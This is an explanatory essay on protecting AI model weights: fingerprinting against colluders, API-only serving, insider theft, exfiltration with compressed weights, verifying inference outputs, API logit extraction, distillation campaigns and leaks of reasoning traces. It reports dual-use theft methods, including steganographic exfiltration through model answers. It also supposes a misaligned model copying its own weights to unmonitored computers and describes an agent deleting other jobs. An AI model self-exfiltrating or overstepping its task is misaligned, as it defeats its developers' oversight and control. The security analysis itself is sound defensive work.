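The developer can respond by giving some fingerprints to more than one customer. If Anna and Ben share a fingerprint, their copies give the same odd answer, so they have no reason to withhold it. *Hey, That's My Model!* (2024), which introduced the Chain & Hash method, has every pair of copies share at least two fingerprints. That takes at least *N*(*N* − 1) fingerprints for *N* copies, or 12 for four customers and 999,000 for a thousand. But if each fingerprint is in only two copies, three customers working together can spot them all, because at least one of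 their copies will always answer differently. *KinGuard* and *DNF* both found that fine-tuning completely erased Chain & Hash fingerprints.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues instead assign fingerprints at random. In their simulation, each of 2,048 copies had a 24.3% chance of receiving any given fingerprint, so with 2,048 fingerprints, a copy holds about 500. If three customers collude and answer only when their copies agree, the developer can still detect the fingerprints that all three copies share, about 29 (2,048 × 0.243³). Each colluder's record includes all 29, while an innocent customer's includes about seven. With more than 2,048 fingerprints, the developer almost always identified at least one of the three colluders.

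The number of fingerprints needed grows slowly with the number of customers but very fast with the number of colluders, *K*. The proven limit is proportional to 2^*K* × *K*^(*K*+1), which is about 20 times larger for three colluders than for two. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues expect groups to stay small because running *K* copies costs *K* times as much as running one. They also assume that colluders give the odd answer whenever their copies agree on it, but the host in the later tests broke that assumption with a single copy.

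Colluders can avoid the running costs by averaging their weights into one model. Suppose the developer hides marks at seven places in the weights, in a different combination for each of seven customers:

| Customer | Places with a mark |
|---|---|
| Anna | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Ben | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Carla | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| David | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Emma | 1, 3, 4, 6 |
| Farid | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| Grace | 1, 2, 4, 7 |

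If Anna and David average their copies, any mark that appears in only one copy drops to half strength. Places 5 and 7 stay at full strength because both copies have marks there. No other customer has marks at both 5 and 7, so the developer can identify Anna and David. Every pair of customers leaves a different pair of places at full strength. *A Secure Fingerprinting Framework for Distributed Image Classification* (2022) uses a seven-customer code of this kind to catch people who average their copies of an image classifier.

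This code can fail if the colluders mix their copies in another way. Anna and David can subtract one copy from the other to find that they differ at places 1, 3, 4 and 6. If they take the marked version at each of these places, the result has all of Emma's marks, and she looks guilty. *BlackCATT* (2026), which deals with models that several parties train together, tested a similar attack in which colluders take each layer from a randomly chosen copy. It reports that its tracing method withstood this attack, and that ordinary marks weren't enough to trace colluders who averaged their copies.

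Tracing also works only after a leak, and many fingerprints have too little room for codes like these, as *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out. The paper presents a way to mark copies of an image generator so that they stop working when someone combines them. This protects against averaging, but it wouldn't stop customers from running their copies side by side.

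## How does serving a model only through an API change the risk of a leak?

A developer can avoid most of the trouble with distributed copies by serving a model only through an API. The software industry adopted this approach long before AI companies did. *Copyright and DRM* describes how, in the early days of computing, a mainframe owner might work out other firms' payrolls for a fee without giving them the program. In 2008 Anderson suggested that software as a service, where customers use a program over the internet, "may be the ultimate copyright protection", since customers can't buy the program, keep an old version or use it offline. By 2020 he was reporting that the industry had been converging on this approach since the early 2010s, and that selling software by subscription made the copy protection issue go away.

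A hobbyist who removes a program's checks still can't get it working if an essential part runs on a server they can't access. Language models suit this arrangement well because users mostly send and receive text.

What goes away, though, is copying by customers. The weights still exist on the developer's servers, and someone can take them from there.

### What the developer gains

In the simple model of leaks, the average time until a leak is 1/(*Nr*), where *N* is the number of holders and *r* is the rate at which each one leaks. Serving a model only through an API removes the users from *N*. The remaining holders are mostly employees, whom the developer knows by name and who would risk their careers by leaking.

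The developer can also cut off access. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential that lets a program use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Because the contractors never had the weights, they couldn't use the model after losing access. Meta needed about as long to disable the leaked link to LLaMA, but by then people already had the files.

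A developer can also withdraw a served model from everyone. In mid-2026, export controls briefly forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026). The two models have identical weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, Fable 5 has broader filters for the general public, while only invited organisations can use Mythos 5. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the filters.

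Servers can keep logs, which should help the developer notice a theft and find the thief, but the logs don't always exist when needed. rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The company's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents it started. People found out only because one agent deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a record. The incident didn't involve stolen weights, but a thief who deleted nothing might have gone unnoticed.

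### Who can still take the weights?

RAND sorts 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories, including stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, physical entry and bribery. The experts it consulted disagreed about many of these, especially those outside ordinary computer security, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger.

One common defence is to require a second person's approval. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic writes that a second employee must approve any request for access to model weights. Suppose 100 employees can make such requests, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of being willing to steal the weights. In a given year, the chance that at least one is willing is about 9.5%, but the chance that at least two are willing is only about 0.5%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a thief may not need an accomplice if a busy colleague approves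 a plausible request, and someone offering bribes can approach two people.

Few employees need to read the weights because, as RAND points out, people who work with a model can usually do so through software that lets them run it but not copy it. Anthropic (2026) lists plans on its policy page, first described in October 2024, to give researchers tools of this kind and to give staff only temporary access to the weights when they need it. The company also planned to plant fake weights on its systems to expose anyone who opened them, since nobody would have a legitimate reason to do so.

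Intruders from outside often begin with an employee's computer or password. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Anthropic's February report describes several measures against this:

- Employees' computers run only approved software.
- Staff log in with a physical key that works only on the genuine site, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful.
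- Staff with special privileges in the cloud must log in again every hour.
- The servers reject sensitive commands from outside approved networks, even if the sender has valid credentials.

An attacker can also get in through a supplier, by compromising a program that the developer uses or a contractor with access to its systems, as happened with the labelling companies. Banerjee adds that a model with goals its developer didn't intend might copy its own weights to computers that nobody monitors. An AI agent working inside the company would already have some of the access that a human intruder has to obtain.

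### How many places hold an "API-only" model?

A model served only through an API can be hosted in several places, though it may seem to users to be in one. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, through its own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through two Amazon clouds for secret and top-secret material. Users of those two clouds need a security clearance, and Anthropic reported that it did not monitor what they did.

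A list of services doesn't show exactly where the weights are, because one company can pass requests on to another's servers. But each additional site that does store them adds people who run the machines or guard the building. If 100 people could take the weights at the developer and each had a leak rate of 0.1% a year, the average wait would be ten years. Four partners with 100 such people each would reduce it to two. (The numbers are invented, and partners may well restrict access more tightly than this.)

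People disagree about how much a cloud company's staff could take. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique, argues that a corporate espionage team at Amazon or Google could extract Claude's weights "without too much difficulty", though at great risk to the company's business and reputation. Confidential computing could make this harder, but an attacker with access to the hardware has ways around it. The critique infers the danger from standard practice in data centres and doesn't show that someone could carry out the theft. Outsiders are unlikely to settle the question because Anthropic keeps some details of its security secret. Amazon and Google also have a financial reason not to try, since both already earn money from selling access to Claude.

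Google's Gemini is more widely distributed than a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because some copies are in customers' own data centres. These are distributed copies even if the customer's employees use them through an API.

Developers can also run more of their own infrastructure. In October 2026, Anthropic added physical security to the goals in its safety roadmap because it was building its own data centres and using more bare-metal servers, which a company runs without a cloud provider's software layer (Anthropic, 2026). This may reduce the number of outsiders near the weights, but it leaves Anthropic to do more of the guarding itself. The total number of sites can still grow. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

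### Moving a terabyte out unnoticed

An intruder who gains access to the weights over a network must still send them somewhere. The time this takes is

time = size ÷ outgoing rate

The thief needs about 11.6 days to transfer one terabyte at one megabyte a second. If the thief can compress the file to a sixteenth of its size, the transfer takes about 17 hours.

| Outgoing rate | 1 terabyte | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
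|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 116 days | 7 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 17 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 10 minutes | under 2 minutes |

A developer can limit how fast data leaves its servers without inconveniencing customers because text takes up little space. A 750-word answer is about 5 kilobytes, so one megabyte per second is enough for 200 such answers per second. Images and video need far more. Anthropic's February report lists limits on outgoing traffic first among its ten notable controls.

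Compression weakens this defence. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could compress a language model much further than companies normally do. Companies compress models to run them cheaply, so the compressed version has to work well straight away, whereas a thief can accept a damaged version and repair it later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues report compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss of ability, and conclude that this could cut the time for a theft from months to days.

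The upper end of that range is less certain than the lower. The researchers tested the abilities of repaired models with up to 7 billion weights, and inferred from a larger model's compressed weights that it might shrink even more. The reduction also depends on how many bits the model uses per weight before compression. In the test behind the sixteenfold figure, the original presumably used 16 bits per weight and the compressed model just over one. Kimi K3 already uses four, so the same treatment would make its file three or four times smaller.

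Brown and colleagues also estimate the thief's chance of finishing before anyone notices. If the developer has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the transfer each day, a thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 5% daily chance of detection, a 100-day transfer would have about a 0.6% chance of success. Compressing the file sixteenfold would shorten the transfer to just over six days and raise that chance to about 73%. They consider several defences and favour a fingerprint in the weights, partly because it is cheap.

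None of this applies to someone who can carry the weights out of the building on a disk.

### Checking the answers

A limit on outgoing traffic can't be zero, because the service has to send answers to its users. Someone who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and collect them through their own account. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit how much hidden data such answers can carry.

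A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then uses random numbers to pick one. A second, trusted computer with the same weights and random numbers should pick almost the same words, with small differences because chips don't always round results identically. Rinberg and colleagues measured the size of these differences. If a server changes its word choices to carry a hidden message, it will sooner or later exceed this normal range, and a thief who stays within the range can hide very little data in the output.

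The check takes less computing time than answering every request twice because the second computer already has the finished answer and can process all its words together. This is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as writing them one by one.

On a model with 30 billion weights, the method left less than 0.5% of the outgoing data available for hidden messages. Suppose a service sends out one terabyte a day and a thief could otherwise use all of it. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take one day without the method and more than 200 days with it, by which time the model might no longer be worth having.

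But if the thief also compresses the weights sixteenfold, the 200 days become about twelve and a half. A more popular service also shortens the time, because one that sends out ten times as much data gives the thief ten times as much data to hide the weights in. The check covers only the answers, so it can't stop a thief who finds another way out of the network. It also assumes that the thief doesn't control the second computer too.

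A model can also be stolen quickly. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who takes control of 10,000 servers and sends a different piece of the model from each. Each piece of a one-terabyte model would be 100 megabytes and would take less than two minutes to send at one megabyte a second. The developer would have to limit the total traffic and be able to stop it automatically, because no employee would react in time.

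By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype that checks whether the answers from its live service come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes its purpose as detecting whether attackers had tampered with a model, though such a check could also help against hidden transfers. While developing the prototype, the company began adding digital signatures to all its internal model traffic, which have so far detected one rare, harmless fault.

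### What can developers withstand?

RAND defines five security levels according to the attackers they should stop. Rinberg and colleagues summarise them roughly as follows:

| Level | A system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | most routine operations by the most capable cyber institutions |
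| SL5 | most of those institutions' top-priority operations |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from national security agencies and leading AI companies. They helped it rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of the 38 attacks would be for each of five classes of attacker. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which somebody could realistically carry out the attack it prevents. The ratings are informed opinions, not measured frequencies, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Each rating also describes a single operation. If one operation had a 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

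Weight security is a common theme in developers' safety policies. It appears in 11 of those compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic has been fairly specific about what it can and can't resist. Its stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, aims to protect weights from most attackers outside governments, such as criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The February report excludes three groups:

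- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten other groups with resources or backing comparable to a state's
- sophisticated insiders

The last exclusion, sophisticated insiders, covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. These are largely the people *N* should count under API-only serving. The two-person rule still applies to them, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will stop them. Before May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. ASL-3 therefore offers a weaker assurance against insiders than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

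According to rud.is, Anthropic repeated in August 2026 that it couldn't stop sophisticated insiders or states using newly discovered flaws, and added that no other frontier developer could either. This is more believable than a claim to be secure because Anthropic is admitting a weakness in its own product, though it has an obvious interest in saying that its competitors are no better. Anthropic also says in its roadmap that it can't guarantee any specific level of protection against future attackers.

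Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the industry reach security roughly in line with SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic doesn't commit to reaching that level alone, arguing that if careful developers paused to improve their protections while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. For its own models, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones.

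Stronger security would probably involve isolating the servers from the internet. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built test versions and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done little work on the physical security those environments would need. A model that serves millions of people can't be completely cut off, because their requests have to reach it.

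### When does the clock start?

Serving a model only through an API avoids the steady risk of a leak through users that begins when a copy ships, because users never receive the weights. Their traffic may still make it easier to transfer the weights out unnoticed.

The risk of a leak begins before release, because the weights are on the developer's servers from the time of training. They may be most valuable while nobody else can use the model. Banerjee thinks a country behind in AI would gain most from stealing an unreleased model that could speed up its own research. The public launch date is therefore a poor starting point for measuring how long served weights stay secret.

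A theft from a server can also be sudden and complete. Part of a weights file is worth far less than the whole, so a thief has good reason to stay hidden until the transfer is finished. A state that stole a model would probably keep quiet afterwards too, since publishing it would cause diplomatic trouble and prompt the developer to tighten its security, as Banerjee notes. Years without a public leak are therefore weaker evidence of secrecy for a served model than for a film disc, because film pirates mostly wanted an audience.

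If a developer keeps a model on its servers for two years and then ships it on phones, the model becomes as exposed as one shipped on phones from the start, though fewer people may want it by then. Retiring a model from service doesn't end the risk of a leak unless the developer also deletes the weights.

### Will secrecy matter for long?

Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, argues that trying to keep weights secret is misguided. He compares them with the source code of Unix, an operating system owned by AT&T. AT&T let universities use the code for research under strict conditions, but the universities largely ignored them, and people passed copies around privately for about twenty years. Around 1995, Linux, which anyone could use and change, became a credible replacement, and the secrecy of Unix lost most of its commercial value. Muffett expects the same to happen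 with AI and thinks companies should publish their models and compete by improving them faster. He considers RAND's recommendations good security policy, but useless for something as widely wanted as a frontier model.

The Unix code leaked because AT&T gave readable copies to universities, much as Meta did with LLaMA. That leak is weak evidence about a model that never leaves its developer's servers. The comparison with Linux is stronger, since secret weights lose much of their value once an open model catches up.

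A short period of secrecy can still be useful. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be a large advance in hacking ability and held it back from general release while preparing safeguards and working with other organisations to secure important software. A thief who published the weights during that time would have given attackers the same tool before the repairs were finished. By August 2026, however, one blogger, writing at rud.is, considered the open model GLM 5.3 just as capable. If that's right, keeping the weights secret delayed attackers' access to such a capable model by less than half a year.

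## What still gets out when the weights stay on the server?

An API sends answers to anyone who pays, including competitors and people who want to know how the model works. With enough answers, these customers may be able to calculate some of the weights or train another model to do the same work. They may also get the model to reveal instructions and notes that the developer meant to hide. None of this requires breaking into a server, so it can begin on the day the service opens.

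### Calculating part of the model

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. Its last layer computes these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of hidden numbers by a table of weights. The largest LLaMA model uses 8,192 hidden numbers to score 32,000 tokens.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this difference in size to recover the last layer of models that OpenAI offered only through its API. Suppose a tiny model has two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*, and four tokens with the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*. An outsider sees only the last column of this table:

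| Prompt | Hidden numbers | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The scores for prompt 3 are twice those for prompt 1 plus those for prompt 2. The scores for any other prompt will also be some mixture of the first two rows, so the model must have two hidden numbers. The outsider can also work out the table of weights from the rows, except for one ambiguity, because the scores would stay the same if the earlier layers made the hidden numbers twice as large and the last layer's weights were half as large.

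OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By raising unlikely tokens into the top five, the team could work out the original scores a few at a time.

Recovering the last layer cost $4 for the small model ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team spent $200 and $800 to find only the hidden dimension (how many numbers feed into the last layer), and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had permitted the tests and confirmed the results, but asked the team not to publish GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension. A separate paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), published an estimate of about 4,096, obtained for under $1,000.

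OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini's team warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial services now give at most the probability of the token the model wrote, and no longer let users adjust token scores. The researchers found that an outsider can still estimate a model's size from these single probabilities and the time the model takes to start answering. On 32 open models, their estimates of the hidden dimension (the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model) were off by 23% on average. For models with more than 3 billion weights, their estimates of the total number of weights were off by about 53%, so a model with 100 billion weights might appear to have 50 or 150 billion.

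The restrictions also made the attack far more expensive. Ellis and colleagues needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of weights, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million tokens.

Even the 2024 attack recovered only a small part of each model. In the largest LLaMA model, the last layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, 0.4% of the total. The attack works because the last layer only multiplies and adds. The earlier layers also contain nonlinear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past them.

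Researchers can recover whole networks from their outputs only when the networks are small and simple. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) describes how to recover such a network's layout along with its weights. Earlier attacks required knowing the layout in advance. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) extends the theory towards the components that language models use, but researchers are still far from recovering a complete production model.

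### Copying what the model can do

A competitor usually wants a model's abilities more than its exact weights. In *distillation*, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a rival's model normally breaks the rival's terms of service.

Anthropic published most of the available figures on such campaigns in 2026. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) covers campaigns by three Chinese companies. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, described in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. In the table,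 an exchange is one request and its answer.

| Accused company | Disclosed | Fake accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | about 24,000 for all three companies | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | (as above) | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | (as above) | over 13 million |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | June | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | September | over 3,500 at the peak | over 151 million |

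The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so the last two rows can't be added. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Spread over 3,500 accounts, that averages about one exchange per account every 100 seconds.

Claude isn't available in China, so the labs went through resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

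According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, Moonshot secretly sent questions from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts and passed off the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such questions in one case and says that Moonshot trained Kimi on the answers. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent their users' conversations to Claude, and that some of these contained names and company data.

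In September, three US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. China's commerce ministry replied to the US agencies that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company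 SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

### How good is the evidence?

Outsiders can't check the account logs. Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic campaigns for limits on chip exports to China and uses these cases to argue for them.

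The US agencies made at least one mistake with dates. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both American models came out after that period, and DeepSeek had released R1 in early 2025. The accusation may still be true, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on its details.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot would have had at most 37 days to collect the data and train on it. Soon after K3's release, a screenshot circulated in which K3 identified itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then found that it did so in a substantial share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной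 открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. K3 could have learned this from Claude's answers on public websites, so it doesn't prove that Moonshot ran a campaign. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers found the evidence lacking, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations.

It is also unclear how much the labs gained. Anthropic says its experiments produced large improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a report that an American company, Thinking Machines, also used distillation, generating early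 training data with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

### Can a developer stop distillation?

A developer can look for accounts that are active around the clock or that reach their usage limit as soon as they are opened. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists these signs, along with ways to make the answers less useful, such as shortening the model's explanations or quietly switching a suspect to a weaker model. But the agencies report that Chinese labs test the answers for such changes, and an honest customer flagged by mistake would pay for worse answers without knowing it.

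Labs can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, because some resellers save and sell their customers' exchanges. The requests come from people who really wanted the answers, so the developer may have nothing suspicious to detect.

Keeping a model off general sale seems to help more. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. But a developer can't do this with a model it wants to sell to millions of people.

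Distillation also takes a lot of computing power, because the copier still has to train a model, while someone who downloads leaked weights does not. Once the copier publishes its own weights, as Moonshot did with K3, everyone else can download them and skip the training too.

### Instructions and hidden reasoning

A chatbot's developer usually gives the model a *system prompt*, instructions that it receives before the user's first message. The model has to read these instructions, so a user may be able to get it to repeat them. Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, and by the next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, had obtained its system prompt. Microsoft later confirmed that it was genuine. This is only one case, but a developer should probably assume that a popular product's prompt will leak within days. The loss is usually small, because the developer can change the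 prompt at any time. Anthropic has published the main prompts for its Claude apps since 2024.

A model's reasoning, the notes it writes while working towards an answer, is worth more to a competitor than its final answers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a small model scored 68.4% on a mathematics test after training on another model's final answers, and 76.0% when the training also included an approximate reconstruction of that model's reasoning.

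Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide the model's full reasoning and show users a summary at most. But the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, and some business customers don't allow the provider to store their data. The providers therefore encrypt the reasoning with a key the customer doesn't have and send it to the customer's computer, which returns it with the next request.

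Each provider appears to have used a single key for all its customers and nearly all its models, so its servers would decrypt notes from a different conversation, customer or model. The strongest models had been thoroughly trained not to reveal their reasoning, but some of the cheaper ones hadn't. Panfilov and colleagues got weaker models from all three providers to write out the notes of stronger ones. They estimated that decoding 10,000 sets of notes would cost about $720 with Anthropic's cheapest model. They couldn't check every word against the original, but the lengths closely matched the amounts the providers had billed. However, no other Claude model could read Fable 5's notes.

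The flaw also exposed customers' secrets. Programmers often publish records of their work with AI agents, including the encrypted blocks, which the programmers can't read. The team found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials in 6,708 such records. Sometimes the programmer had asked the agent to remove private data before publication, and the agent had listed that data in its hidden notes.

Another researcher, Green, had told the providers in May 2026 that the blocks were interchangeable, but by Green's account they didn't acknowledge any security implications. Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July and reported the results to the providers before publishing in August. All the providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working. According to TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces*, the providers restricted the sharing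 of keys between models. Panfilov and colleagues recommend tying each block to one user and one conversation, or keeping the notes on the server.

The encryption keys never leaked. As far as anyone has shown, only the provider's servers can decrypt the blocks, so a change on those servers can also protect blocks that are already online. The makers of Blu-ray could not do this for discs they had already sold. But notes that someone decoded before the change stay exposed, and TechTalks advises companies that posted such records to assume others can read them.

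### Access to Claude Mythos

Outsiders can also gain access to a model that the developer has reserved for a few customers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to selected companies. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They were still using it when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, though apparently not for cyberattacks.

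One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, Fortune reported. The group used this person's access and guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment. It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.

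This appears to be the incident in which contractors obtained an API key that gave them access for about two weeks. The restriction on who could use Mythos failed on the first day, faster than LLaMA's weights leaked. The weights did not leak, but two weeks of access would have been long enough to find flaws in other people's software or to collect answers for distillation.

### How long before an open model catches up?

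Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones and says the gap has been stable for several years. This is an essayist's estimate, but it matches the low end of the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cite. When it was released, the open model K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests, including programming, but trailed the newest closed models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, overall.

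Open models' lag of six months behind closed ones limits what protecting the weights can achieve. In the earlier example of 100 people with access, where the average wait for a leak was ten years, the chance of a leak within six months is about 5%. Adding the four partner companies raises it to about 22%. Either way, an open model would usually catch up before the weights leaked.

Some open models may owe part of their ability to distillation, so the six-month lag doesn't measure independent progress. If the accusations against Moonshot are right, K3 would have come later or been weaker without Claude's answers. The lag would then already reflect what leaks through APIs, and it would be longer if developers could stop distillation, though nobody has measured how much longer.
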